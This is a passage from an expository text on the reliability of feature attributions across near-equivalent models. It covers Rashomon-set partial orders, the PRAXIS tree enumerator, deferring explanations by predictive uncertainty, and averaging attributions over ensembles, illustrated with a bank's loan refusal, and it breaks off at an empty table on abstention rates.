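### Partial orders for a single input

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, apply the rule of agreement to attributions on one input. Let $\phi_i(f)$ be the score of feature $i$ under model $f$. They first check that every good model puts the prediction on the same side of its average output, since otherwise the models' scores don't explain the same thing. They then keep only the features whose score has the same sign in every good model, and rank the features that remain by

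$$i \preceq j \iff |\phi_i(f)| \le |\phi_j(f)| \ \text{ for every } f \in \mathcal R_\epsilon$$

If two good models order a pair of features differently, the pair stays unranked. The result is a partial order, which can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each feature to every less important one.

Suppose the bank adds two features to models A and B, finds a third good model C, and obtains these invented scores for our applicant:

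| Feature | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Debt | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Short employment | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Credit lines | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Credit lines drop out because their sign differs between models. Missed payments and debt both outrank short employment in every model, but their order in model A is the reverse of that in B and C, so they are not ranked against each other. The bank would tell her that missed payments and debt were the main reasons, in no particular order, followed by her short employment. It should add that it left out credit lines because their effect is unclear, or she may assume they had no effect.

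Two of the three models give the credit lines a positive score, and a bank might prefer to go by the majority. Laberge and colleagues object that majorities can produce circular rankings, which unanimity can't. If one model ranks three features as missed payments, debt, employment; a second as debt, employment, missed payments; and a third as employment, missed payments, debt, then two of the three put missed payments above debt, two put debt above employment, and two put employment above missed payments. They also argue that if the bank set the tolerance so that every model within it is good enough, one dissenting model puts a claim in doubt, even if 999 others support it.

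One illustration uses five small neural networks trained on an artificial problem in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have exactly the same role. At an input where both had the same value, four networks gave $x_2$ the larger score. The fifth, which was the second most accurate, gave $x_1$ the larger score. Leaving the pair unranked was correct because the two features had the same role and value. All five networks still ranked both features above a third, and they disagreed on whether the score of a fourth feature, which had no effect on the outcome, was positive or negative. The partial order never contradicts the rankings produced by averaging the same models' scores or ranks.

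A harder case comes from COMPAS. Laberge and colleagues compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a COMPAS risk score of 6 with a 54-year-old white man with three priors and a score of 3. They fitted kernel regressions to the COMPAS scores and used integrated gradients to explain the gap, with the older man as the baseline. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the younger man's higher score. Race's contribution was negative in some of the models with a regularised loss within 2% of the best, but age had a positive contribution and was the most important feature in all of them.

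Laberge and colleagues infer that reasonable explanations exist that do not rely on race. But someone who suspects discrimination wants to know how COMPAS itself used race, and the fact that a different model could have produced similar scores without race doesn't show that. The fitted models were also crude substitutes for COMPAS. They used 7 features, compared with its 137 factors, and had a typical error of about 2 points on a 10-point scale. Laberge and colleagues call the analysis a proof of concept, not a finding about COMPAS.

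### Finding the good models

Making a claim about every good model requires a way to search all of them. This is easy for linear models, because the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid and a formula gives the highest and lowest value of any score, or of the difference between two scores. Laberge and colleagues extend the formula to additive models and kernel regression.

For random forests, they train 1,000 trees and consider every forest made of at least $m$ of them, with $m$ large enough to keep even the worst possible error within the tolerance. The lowest score that any of these forests can give a feature is the average of the feature's $m$ lowest scores among the single trees, so they can find it by sorting 1,000 numbers instead of searching an enormous number of forests.

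Single decision trees have no such formula. With 20 yes-or-no features and a depth of 4, there are about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible trees. Two algorithms, TreeFARMS and SORTeD, can list every good tree exactly, but their time and memory grow exponentially with the depth and the number of features. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present a much faster approximation. A tree's cost is its number of errors plus a penalty for each leaf, and the budget is the highest cost that still counts as good. PRAXIS then works down from the root:

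1. For every feature on which the tree could split the records, a quick heuristic builds a reasonable subtree on each side. If the two subtrees together cost more than the budget, PRAXIS discards the split.
2. For each remaining split, it searches the left side with whatever budget the heuristic's right subtree leaves over, and then the right side with whatever the best left subtree leaves over.
3. If it finds a better subtree than the heuristic did, the other side's budget grows and PRAXIS searches that side again.

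Heile and colleagues compared it with the two exact algorithms and with RESPLIT, an earlier approximation. The times below are for trees of depth 5 within 3% of the best cost. A dash means the algorithm did not finish within 90 hours and 200 GB of memory.

| Dataset | Records | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | RESPLIT | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s | 12 s | 7 s | 65 s |
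| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s | 49 s | 11 min | 9 min |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 s | 39 min | 18 h | – |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s | 43 min | 34 h | – |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | 50 min | 37 h | – | – |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min | – | – | – |

On the credit data, it used about 250 MB of memory, compared with 14 GB for SORTeD. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of good trees it finds, so a very large Rashomon set still takes a while to compute.

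PRAXIS may miss some good trees. Suppose the budget is 103 and the heuristic finds subtrees with objective values of 60 and 45 for some split. PRAXIS discards the split because the total is 105, even if the best possible subtrees would have totaled 102. Where an exact algorithm could supply the full list, PRAXIS recovered at least 98.4% of the good trees on average for every dataset, and usually all of them. Heile and colleagues think that so few omissions are unlikely to change later results. That seems right for an average such as the Rashomon importance distribution, but it is less certain for a claim about every good tree, which a single missing tree could refute. The missing trees are also the ones the heuristic handles badly, so they may be unusual in other ways.

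Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the budget, so if two of them disagree about a feature, good models really do disagree about it. If they all agree, a good tree missing from the list could still disagree, unless the list is complete. The same is true of sampling, the usual approach for neural networks, which means training many models and keeping the good ones. If 1% of the good models give a feature a negative score, 36 models drawn at random will all give it a positive one about 70% of the time, and it takes 299 models to have a 95% chance of finding an exception. Training runs are also not random draws from the Rashomon set. On four large datasets, Heile and colleagues reran their heuristic on bootstrap samples for as long as PRAXIS took, and it found few or none of the good trees that PRAXIS found. Laberge and colleagues suggest training a few networks to be as different from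 one another as possible, but leave this to future work.

### The tolerance and the model class

Even when the search for good models is complete, the result depends on the tolerance. In the linear example with best weights of 0.3, every good model gives both features a positive weight if $\epsilon$ is below $0.09(1 - r^2)$. This limit is 9% of the outcome's variance when the features are independent, but only 0.18% when their correlation is 0.99. A bank with features this correlated could report "your credit lines raised your risk" as a finding that all good models support if it set the tolerance at 0.1%, but not if it chose 1%.

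Laberge and colleagues choose the tolerance by plotting the share of possible statements that all good models agree on against the error allowed, and looking for a point after which small increases in tolerance eliminate few further statements. This makes the results less sensitive to the exact choice, but it also lets the wish to have something to report influence which models count as good. It would be better to base the tolerance on the amount of data. Fisher and colleagues relate the tolerance to the probability that the range of values across good models contains the value for the best model in the class, and Marx and colleagues build confidence sets for explanations on a similar principle. The bank could also avoid choosing a tolerance by reporting the one at which each claim fails.

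The choice of model class matters at least as much as the cut-off. Adding models to the class without changing the cut-off can only remove points of agreement. With no limit on the class, hardly any might remain, as Black and colleagues' theorem about gradients suggests. Whoever limits the class is deciding which functions are plausible, much as a Bayesian does with a prior. So this view still requires arbitrary choices, but fewer than a Bayesian approach, since nobody has to say how plausible each model is relative to the others.

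A narrow class of models can make agreement look stronger than it is. In an experiment on census data, Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest made from at least 798 of them. For one woman whose income the forests underestimated, none gave her gender more than a negligible score. The researchers suggest that a company she was suing could argue in court that there was no chance that any of its models relied on gender. But any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, and all the trees come from the same training procedure, so a court should want to know what a different kind of model would have done.

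Unanimous models can also be wrong. Laberge and colleagues fitted additive models to house prices and examined a house that had sold for $466,000. Every model in the Rashomon set ranked the quality of the house as the most important feature, which may well be correct, but every one also predicted too low a price, between $350,000 and $415,000.

The opposite objection is that requiring good models to agree leaves too few statements to report. In the census experiment, the models agreed on 54% of the statements that a single model would have supported. For house prices, the researchers first removed one feature from each highly correlated pair because they suspected that such features would make the models disagree more. A bank that did the same with debt and credit lines would have to choose which one to keep before the analysis began.

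The bank could instead make claims about debt and credit lines together, since the scores of two highly correlated features can vary widely between models while their sum hardly changes. Models A and B both give the two features a combined score of 1.6. The bank can safely tell our applicant that her borrowing as a whole raised her risk, which is more informative than saying nothing about the credit lines.

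If the bank used model A but left her credit lines out of the refusal notice because model B disagrees, it could break the US rule on disclosing the principal reasons for a refusal. The points on which the models agree are safer to use as advice about what to change than as an explanation of why the bank refused her.

### Choosing a simple model from the set

The bank can also use its list of good models to decide which one to deploy. Heile and colleagues describe a procedure in which an algorithm lists the Rashomon set and the user then picks the model that best meets other needs, such as fairness, consistency with known causes or the use of particular features. This suits people who can't state all their requirements in advance, because they only have to go through the list again to check a new one. A small decision tree also needs no separate attribution method, since anyone can follow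 its few questions from top to bottom.

In the bank's case, a model that computes risk as $0.8d$ fits the records about as well as A and B, and also gives our applicant a risk of 1.6. If the bank deployed it, her debt would be the only reason for the refusal. That explanation would be accurate for the deployed model and would not mention a factor whose direction of effect is in doubt. Closing some credit lines would not change her score as long as the bank kept the model.

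This works only if the set contains a model simple enough to read. PRAXIS produces lists of shallow trees with yes-or-no features, and for photographs or medical scans there may be no such tree with competitive accuracy. Choosing from a list also makes the moral hazard Hancox-Li described easier to exploit, because a lender could search the list for the most convenient model. And the choice is not evidence about borrowers. The model $0.8d$ leaves out credit lines because the bank preferred a formula with one feature, and the records are still just as compatible with models A and B.

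## Whether to withhold explanations when the model is uncertain

A bank could withhold the whole explanation when its model is too uncertain about an applicant, instead of deciding which scores to report. This option is attractive because predictive uncertainty takes little compute, whereas measuring how much an attribution varies requires explaining the prediction of every member of an ensemble. If the spread of the members' predictions were a reliable substitute for that measurement, the bank would know whether an attribution was reliable before computing any.

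Withholding explanations when the model is uncertain has some intuitive support. A model trained on few records like the applicant's has to extrapolate, so its behaviour around her record depends partly on chance in training. An attribution can describe that behaviour accurately and still give her little useful information.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, whose uncertainty estimators appeared earlier, work out the saving. Suppose an uncertainty estimate takes $m$ runs of the model, an explanation takes $d$ runs, and the bank withholds a share $\nu$ of its explanations. Relative to explaining every decision, the cost is

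$$q = \frac{m}{d} + (1-\nu)$$

With 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout and 5,000 altered copies for LIME, $m/d = 0.01$, so withholding half the explanations reduces computation to 51% of what explaining every input would take. In a random forest, calculating the variance across trees takes almost no computation beyond the prediction itself. Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest using a more thorough attribution method for uncertain inputs instead of withholding their explanations. That would reduce estimation error, but it would not help the bank decide between models A and B.

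### Choosing an explanation by the kind of uncertainty

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose a rule that uses both kinds of uncertainty:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, reject the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks relevant training data.
2. If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, give a counterfactual, an example of a similar case with a different outcome.
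3. If both are low, give a feature attribution.

High aleatoric uncertainty suggests that, among people similar to the applicant, some repay and others default. Small changes to her record might then change the prediction. That would make attributions fragile, but it would also mean that a counterfactual is close by. Zhu and colleagues use the nearest training record with a different label, so the counterfactual is always a real case.

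They tested the rule on ten small public datasets with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the majority label of the seven most similar training records. To measure how robust a SHAP attribution $\phi$ is, they use the largest change in the scores relative to the change in the input, over points within a distance of 0.1:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le 0.1} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

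A large $L$ means a fragile attribution. When aleatoric uncertainty was estimated from the nearest neighbours, records with higher uncertainty tended to have closer counterfactuals on all ten datasets, with rank correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. This is nearly guaranteed by construction, because the counterfactual is the nearest record whose label differs from the majority, and if the seven neighbours have mixed labels, that record must be one of them. When a random forest supplied the estimate instead, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to 0.30.

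SHAP attributions were usually more fragile at high aleatoric uncertainty. With the nearest-neighbour estimate, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.68. After Zhu and colleagues removed the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty, they ranged from −0.05 to 0.68. With the forest's estimate, the same step strengthened the correlation on four datasets and weakened it on five.

These results concern the choice between counterfactuals and attributions. There is much less evidence for rejecting explanations. It consists of curves showing how many explanations each threshold rejects, and the most uncertain test case from each of two datasets. In a dataset of glass samples, the most uncertain sample was an outlier on a plot of the two features with the highest SHAP scores, barium content and refractive index. For handwritten digits, the researchers trained a network on only 2,000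 images to limit its performance, and the counterfactual for its most uncertain image made no sense. These cases show that some uncertain predictions have useless explanations, but not that explanations generally get worse as epistemic uncertainty rises. Zhu and colleagues report no correlation between the two.

A US lender also couldn't follow the first step of the rule without withholding the decision as well, because it must give a refused applicant its principal reasons. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) proposes this kind of system, in which a model abstains from predicting when it can't offer a satisfactory explanation. Existing systems that abstain do so when a wrong prediction is likely, and the paper objects that they ignore the quality of the explanation. It therefore proposes that a system must learn to assess explanation quality separately.

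### Stability when the input changes

Mikriukov and colleagues' 2026 study contains the most detailed evidence that predictive uncertainty can identify bad explanations. It uses four tabular datasets and one set of images:

| Dataset | Task | Inputs | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | Low or high quality score | 6,497 | 11 | 2 |
| Dry Bean | Variety of bean | 13,611 | 16 | 7 |
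| Rice | Variety of rice | 3,810 | 7 | 2 |
| Ecoli | Location of a protein in the cell | 336 | 7 | 8 |
| PlantVillage | Disease on tomato leaves | 5,626 | 128 × 128 colour images | 3 |

The researchers trained logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and two kinds of gradient-boosted trees on the tabular data, and a convolutional network on the images. The boosted trees have no built-in uncertainty estimate that is quick to compute, so they used the variance of a random forest trained for the same task. They warn that this substitute could be misleading where the two models' decision boundaries differ. The attribution methods were SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and two methods that average gradients or integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input.

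The basic test changes an input slightly, recomputes the attribution for the same model, and compares the two feature rankings. For tabular data, the comparison uses Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The changes included random noise, missing values filled in with the median, and values swapped between inputs. For the neural network, the researchers also used adversarial changes, which an algorithm designs to disrupt the prediction.

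For their main result, they averaged $\tau$ and epistemic uncertainty over up to 100 inputs at each noise level, then correlated the two averages across the noise levels. Nearly every combination of dataset, model and method gave a correlation below −0.6, which they count as strong. Swapping values between inputs gave weaker correlations, as did the small Ecoli dataset. For the tomato leaves, where a measure of image similarity replaced $\tau$, the correlation was −1.0.

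Such a correlation shows that noise raises uncertainty and destabilises attributions, but not that uncertainty identifies the unstable ones. In an invented example with three noise levels, one applicant has uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and stabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Another has uncertainties of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and stabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. When the two applicants are averaged at each level, uncertainty and stability have a correlation of −1. Yet the more uncertain applicant has the more stable attribution at every level, so a bank that used uncertainty to decide would withhold the more stable explanation. The correlations also used few levels, seven for ordinary noise and only three or four for the adversarial attacks. With three levels, unrelated numbers would produce a perfect −1 one time in six.

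Mikriukov and colleagues ran a separate test on individual inputs, using the random forest and SHAP. They divided the test inputs of the three larger tabular datasets into equal groups with low, medium and high uncertainty, and drew 50 inputs at random from each. They measured uncertainty on the clean inputs, then added noise at three levels, with ten random draws at each. On every dataset and at every noise level, attributions were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, somewhat less stable in the medium group and much less stable in the high group. This is good evidence that, for these forests, uncertainty predicts which attributions will change when the input changes slightly.

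### How much deferral helps

The researchers then simulated a system that withholds, or defers, explanations for the most uncertain inputs. They took 500 test inputs from each dataset at ten noise levels, which gave 5,000 cases, and counted an attribution as stable if its $\tau$ with the clean attribution was at least 0.7. The table shows the share of delivered explanations that were stable. The figures for no deferral follow from the study's precision and recall. The last column gives the share of all stable explanations that are still delivered when the system defers half of all explanations.

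| Dataset | None deferred | 30% deferred | 50% deferred | 90% deferred | Stable ones kept at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | about 64% | 68.7% | 73.5% | 93.2% | 57.0% |
| Dry Bean | about 81% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Rice | about 88% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 57.0% |

Deferral works very well for beans and rice, although most of their explanations were stable to begin with. Deferring half is more than necessary for these datasets. When the system defers only 30% for beans, nearly all delivered explanations are stable, and it keeps 85.4% of the stable ones, compared with 61.4% when it defers half. On the wine data, deferring half raises the share of delivered explanations that are stable by only about nine percentage points. About 55% of the withheld wine explanations were stable, so by this standard the system would often withhold an explanation unnecessarily.

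The results may make the method look slightly better than it is. The researchers measured uncertainty on the noisy inputs and pooled all noise levels, so some of the deferred cases may simply have been the noisiest ones.

For the neural network with LIME, deferral made the wine explanations slightly less stable. Their average $\tau$ was 0.747 with no deferral, 0.729 after deferring 30%, 0.725 after 50% and 0.722 after 70%. At 50% deferral, the withheld explanations must therefore have averaged 0.769, compared with 0.725 for those delivered. Mikriukov and colleagues describe stability here as nearly constant, which is fair given the small change, but their general statement that stability rises with deferral is wrong for this case. Stability did rise for the same network and method on the other two datasets when half the explanations were deferred, from 0.635 to 0.692 for beans and from 0.751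 to 0.811 for rice.

They attribute the weak results for wine to uncertainty that varies too little between inputs to separate them. As a check, they propose the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the uncertainty divided by its mean. For the forest it was 0.50 on wine, 1.57 on beans and 1.44 on rice, which is consistent with their explanation. But on wine the neural network's value was 0.71, higher than the forest's, and yet deferral helped only the forest. LIME's sampling error could have weakened the network's result, though it would not obviously reverse it. A bank should therefore measure the effect of deferral for its own model and attribution method before relying on it.

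### Whether the removal test measures faithfulness

An attribution can be stable and still identify the wrong features, so Mikriukov and colleagues also tested faithfulness. They took the 50 most uncertain inputs, the 50 least uncertain and 50 random ones. For each input, they set the one to five features with the largest SHAP scores to their training-data medians and recorded the squared change in the log odds. The predictions changed much more for the least uncertain inputs. The researchers conclude that SHAP finds the features that matter when uncertainty is low and often misses them when it is high.

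A difference in confidence between the groups could produce the same result. Suppose the log odds are the sum of two features' scores, and replacing a feature removes its score. One applicant has scores of 3 and 1, so her log odds are 4 and her predicted probability is 98%. Another has scores of 0.3 and 0.1, so her predicted probability is 60%. Removing the top feature changes the log odds by 3 for the first applicant and by 0.3 for the second. The squared changes are 9 and 0.09, a hundredfold difference, even though both attributions are exactly right.

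The groups almost certainly differed in confidence. Probabilities that average to $p$ have a variance of at most $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but less than 0.05 when $p$ is 95%. The forest's predictions therefore can't be confident on the inputs where its trees vary most. Log odds add to the problem because a fall from 99% to 98% changes them by 0.70, while a fall from 50% to 49% changes them by only 0.04. The researchers chose log odds to avoid the opposite distortion, in which a confident prediction barely moves on the probability scale.

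One control would be to remove randomly chosen features from the same inputs. In the example, removing the other feature changes the log odds by 1 for one applicant and 0.1 for the other. The top feature has three times that effect for both applicants, so neither attribution looks worse. The study's random group is not such a control, because it consists of random inputs from which the researchers also removed the top-scoring features.

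Another of their tests adds columns of pure noise to the data, retrains the model and measures the original features' share of the total SHAP score. That share was higher for inputs with low uncertainty. Using a share reduces the effect of the scores' overall size. But a model trained with noise columns may really use them, in which case an attribution that credits them is faithful. The test suggests that models rely more on irrelevant features when they are uncertain, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of SHAP.

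### Agreement when the model changes

In 2022, Brunet and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty of a prediction is a good guide to how well explanations of it agree. For 1,000 applicants in each of three datasets, they computed the prediction's epistemic uncertainty across near-equivalent models and the agreement between those models' explanations. They measured agreement as the average share of the top five features that two explanations had in common with the same sign. If predictive uncertainty were a good guide, it should have a strong negative correlation with agreement.

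On UCI Credit Card and Safe Driver, the rank correlation ranged from −0.17 to 0.23 across the experimental setups. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranged from −0.34 to −0.58. A rule that withheld explanations when the model was uncertain would have helped somewhat on Give Me Some Credit. On the other two datasets, it would have chosen applicants almost at random, or even favoured those whose explanations varied more.

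The two studies don't contradict each other, because the 2026 study tests whether attributions stay stable when the input changes, while the 2022 study tests whether they stay stable when the model changes. Under model A, our applicant's debt scores 1.2 and her credit lines 0.4. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both features, these scores vary by about 0.06 and 0.02, so their order practically never changes. The same is true under model B, where the scores are 1.8 and −0.2. Since both models also give her the same risk, she would pass both the stability test and the uncertainty check, but the sign of her credit-line score would still depend on which model the bank had trained. This can happen because, by the covariance identity, low predictive uncertainty means only that the differences between the models' scores cancel in the total. A selective ensemble, which abstains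 when its members disagree on the label, would not abstain either.

The studies also differ in their datasets, models and measures of agreement, so the change of question may not explain the whole gap. A forest's variance might predict agreement between retrained forests better than the credit results suggest, but we can't tell from these experiments because Mikriukov and colleagues never compared two models' attributions for the same input.

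*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a 2026 study, proposes a reliability score for each input based directly on how well the attributions of several accurate models match. In 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets, pairs of models that predicted the same label had SHAP rankings with a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. Predicting the same label is a weaker condition than the equal predictions of models A and B, because two models can give the same label with very different confidence. The study also found that attributions agreed much better among models of one type than between types, such as trees and linear models. The variance across a forest's trees could therefore be low for an applicant whose explanation would change under logistic regression. Checking for this requires computing several attributions, which loses much of the computational saving that made predictive uncertainty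 attractive.

There may be a cheaper compromise. Two models that agree at the applicant's record but have different slopes will disagree nearby. If we add independent noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each feature and average the predictive variance over many noisy copies, then for small $\sigma$

$$E_\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_m\big[f_m(x+\varepsilon)\big] \approx \mathrm{Var}_m\big[f_m(x)\big] + \sigma^2\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_m\!\left[\frac{\partial f_m}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

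The last term measures how much the models' gradients differ. For models A and B it equals $0.045\sigma^2$, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the standard deviation of our applicant's predicted risk rises from 0 to about 0.11. This calculation needs only predictions, not attributions. Its weakness is that some noisy copies are unlike anyone in the bank's records. Neither study tested whether this quantity predicts agreement between models' attributions.

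### Noisy text

A third possible standard for an explanation is plausibility, which is how well it matches what people consider important. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, compared plausibility with uncertainty. They fine-tuned five language models of up to about 350 million parameters on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), classifying the sentiment of tweets (SemEval) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). Human annotators had marked the important words in the test texts, and the researchers measured how highly four gradient-based attribution methods ranked those words.

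They also altered between 5% and 95% of the words in seven ways, including typing errors, synonyms, blank tokens and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. They estimated uncertainty from the entropy of a single prediction and with Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives the range of rank correlations between uncertainty and plausibility for correctly classified texts, across all models, all methods and both uncertainty measures.

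| Dataset | Annotated texts | Original texts | Including altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62 | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.38 to 0.00 |
| SemEval | 1,659 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| HateXplain | 1,142 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

The expected negative relationship between uncertainty and agreement with human annotations appears only in the film reviews. That dataset has 62 original texts, so a correlation weaker than about 0.25 could easily be chance. On the other two datasets, the models' attributions matched the human annotations better when the models were more uncertain, so a system that withheld explanations for uncertain predictions would have withheld the more plausible ones.

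Marjanović and colleagues suggest that models trained on noisy text, such as tweets, become better at finding the important words when they are uncertain. They also note that some alterations made the hate-speech models less uncertain and their attributions less plausible, which would raise the correlation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was already positive for the original texts. Another possibility is that annotators marked more words in the difficult texts, which would make it easier for any ranking to score well.

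A model may rely on words that no person would mark, so plausibility doesn't measure faithfulness. It also doesn't measure whether a retrained model would rely on the same words. The study therefore doesn't settle the disagreement over tabular data, but it does reveal a problem with any rule based on uncertainty. On the film reviews, leetspeak sharply reduced the accuracy of BERT, one of the five models, with little or no increase in either uncertainty measure. A system that withheld explanations only when the model was uncertain would still have explained many wrong predictions.

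### An experiment that could decide the matter

To test whether predictive uncertainty can substitute for attribution uncertainty, researchers would need to vary both the input and the model in the same experiment. They could train a few hundred models on Mikriukov and colleagues' three larger tabular datasets and Brunet and colleagues' three credit and insurance datasets, varying only the seed in one set of models and the type of model in another. They would use half of the models to measure predictive uncertainty for each test input and the other half to compute attributions, so that one odd model could not affect both measurements. Every attribution would use the same baseline and background samples.

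For each input, the researchers would record how stable each model's attribution is under noise and how often different models agree on the top features and their signs. They would then report the share of delivered explanations that meet each standard when the most uncertain 30% or 50% of inputs are deferred and when none are. They would also need to make this comparison separately among inputs with similar predicted probabilities. If uncertainty no longer helped there, the bank could use the confidence of its single deployed model and avoid the extra computation of an ensemble. The experiment should also include the variance over noisy copies and the direct comparison of two or three models' attributions, to show how much accuracy improves with additional computation.

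A bank could reasonably use uncertainty to decide which explanations to withhold if uncertainty predicted agreement between models on most datasets and for most attribution methods. Until someone tests this, the evidence supports the narrower use of flagging attributions that might change if the applicant's data were slightly wrong.

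## Whether averaging over models makes attributions more accurate

A bank that has trained several models to measure its uncertainty could also average their attributions and give the applicant the result. An average varies less than a single model's score, so she would get nearly the same reasons if the bank retrained all its models. Whether those reasons are more accurate depends on whether they should describe the model that made the decision or how debt and credit lines actually affect repayment.

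If the bank decides with the average of its models, the mean attribution from gradients, integrated gradients or Shapley values is exact for the averaged model, by the linearity result that Bykov and colleagues proved. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial order*, the first version of their work on partial orders, add that when an explainer estimates the scores by sampling, it must use the same random seed for every model.

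If the bank uses one model to make decisions, averaging makes the explanation worse. The mean score for our applicant's credit lines is 0.1, while the deployed model's score is either 0.4 or −0.2, so the mean is off by 0.3 either way. Averaging more models reduces the expected error but can't remove it. If retraining gives scores with variance $s^2$, the expected squared distance between the deployed model's score and the average of $K$ other models is $s^2(1 + 1/K)$, which never falls below $s^2$. The bank could avoid this error by explaining the deployed model.

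### Error that averaging removes and error that it leaves

Now suppose the attribution should describe borrowers. Let $R^*$ be the score the applicant's credit lines would get under the true relationship, and write the score from model $m$ as

$$R_m = R^* + b + e_m$$

Here $b$ is the error shared by every model that the training procedure produces, and $e_m$ is the part that changes with the seed, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. If the training runs are independent, then for the mean $\bar R$ of $K$ models

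$$E\big[(\bar R - R^*)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{K}, \qquad E\big[(\bar R - \bar R')^2\big] = \frac{2s^2}{K}$$

where $\bar R'$ is the mean from a second, independent ensemble. The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula, so two large ensembles will agree closely however wrong they both are.

Linear regression gives an extreme example. With two features correlated at 0.99 and 100 records, least squares has a single best solution, so a hundred models retrained with different seeds would all have the same weights. But at an input of $(1, 1)$, each score has a standard error of 0.71 because the dataset is small. If both true weights are 0.3, about a third of such datasets give the first feature the wrong sign in all hundred models.

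Averaging does offer one guarantee. For any fixed target, including the truth,

$$(\bar R - R^*)^2 = \frac1K\sum_m (R_m - R^*)^2 - \frac1K\sum_m (R_m - \bar R)^2$$

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individual models minus their variance. It is therefore never larger than the expected squared error of a model picked at random.

Averaging carries no such guarantee for the sign of a score. Suppose retraining produces model A or model B with equal probability, and the true score for the credit lines is −0.2. A single model has an expected squared error of 0.18, and averaging 25 models roughly halves it to 0.094. But a single model has the correct sign half the time, while the average of 25 has it only about 5% of the time, because at most eight of the 25 can be model A. A bank that tells applicants only whether a factor counted for or against them would therefore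 be right more often with one model in this example.

### Agreement between ensembles

In 2021, Black and colleagues measured how much averaging improves consistency. They used five tabular datasets and two image datasets, mostly from finance and medicine. They varied training in two ways, either changing the starting weights or removing a single record from the training data. For each kind of variation, they trained 500 networks on each tabular dataset and 200 on each image dataset. They then drew random ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 20 networks and compared the input gradients of different ensembles on the same test inputs.

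The table shows how many of the five highest-scoring features two single networks shared when they differed only in their starting weights. For comparison, it also shows how many features one network's attributions for two different inputs shared.

| Dataset | Same input, two networks | Two inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Adult (census income) | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
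| Warfarin dosing | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Colorectal tissue | 3.2 | 0.0 |

On German Credit, two networks' top five features for the same applicant overlapped only slightly more than one network's top five for two different applicants. Networks whose training data differed by one record agreed more, sharing about 2.5 of the five features. The brain recordings have 178 successive measurements as features, and changing a network's starting weights altered the top five as much as switching to another recording. Neighbouring measurements in a recording may be nearly interchangeable, so the overlap could understate how similar the attributions were.

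Averaging made the attributions much more consistent. Black and colleagues report that it doubled agreement on key measures, on average, and that similarity rose linearly with the number of networks. The rise can't stay linear, because a correlation can't exceed 1. If each network's attribution is a common pattern plus independent noise, and single networks correlate at $r$, then averages of $K$ networks correlate at

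$$r_K = \frac{Kr}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

Single networks on German Credit had a correlation of 0.28. The formula predicts 0.66 for ensembles of 5, 0.80 for 10 and 0.89 for 20. These values would be the same whether the common pattern was right or wrong.

The averages also don't quite explain the ensembles' decisions. Black and colleagues' ensembles predict by majority vote, but their attributions average the networks' gradients towards the winning class. Suppose three networks give an applicant default probabilities of 51%, 51% and 10%. The ensemble refuses her by two votes to one, although the average probability is 37%, which would have led to approval. The mean attribution explains something close to that average rather than the vote that decided the refusal.

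### When selective ensembles abstain

To make the predictions themselves consistent, Black and colleagues let an ensemble abstain when its vote is too close. A selective ensemble works as follows:

1. Each of the $n$ networks votes for a label, and the procedure counts the votes $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the two most popular labels.
2. A two-sided binomial test asks how likely such an uneven split would be if both labels were equally popular among all the networks that training could produce.
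3. If the $p$-value is at most $\alpha$, the ensemble returns the winning label. Otherwise it abstains.

For every input, the ensemble has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of returning a label other than the one most retrained networks would choose. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the test requires at least 9 of 10 votes, 12 of 15, or 15 of 20. Five networks are too few, because even a unanimous vote has a $p$-value of 0.0625. Ensembles of five therefore abstained on every input, which makes their perfect consistency meaningless.

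With random starting weights, abstention rates were as follows:

| Dataset | 10 networks | 15 networks | 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
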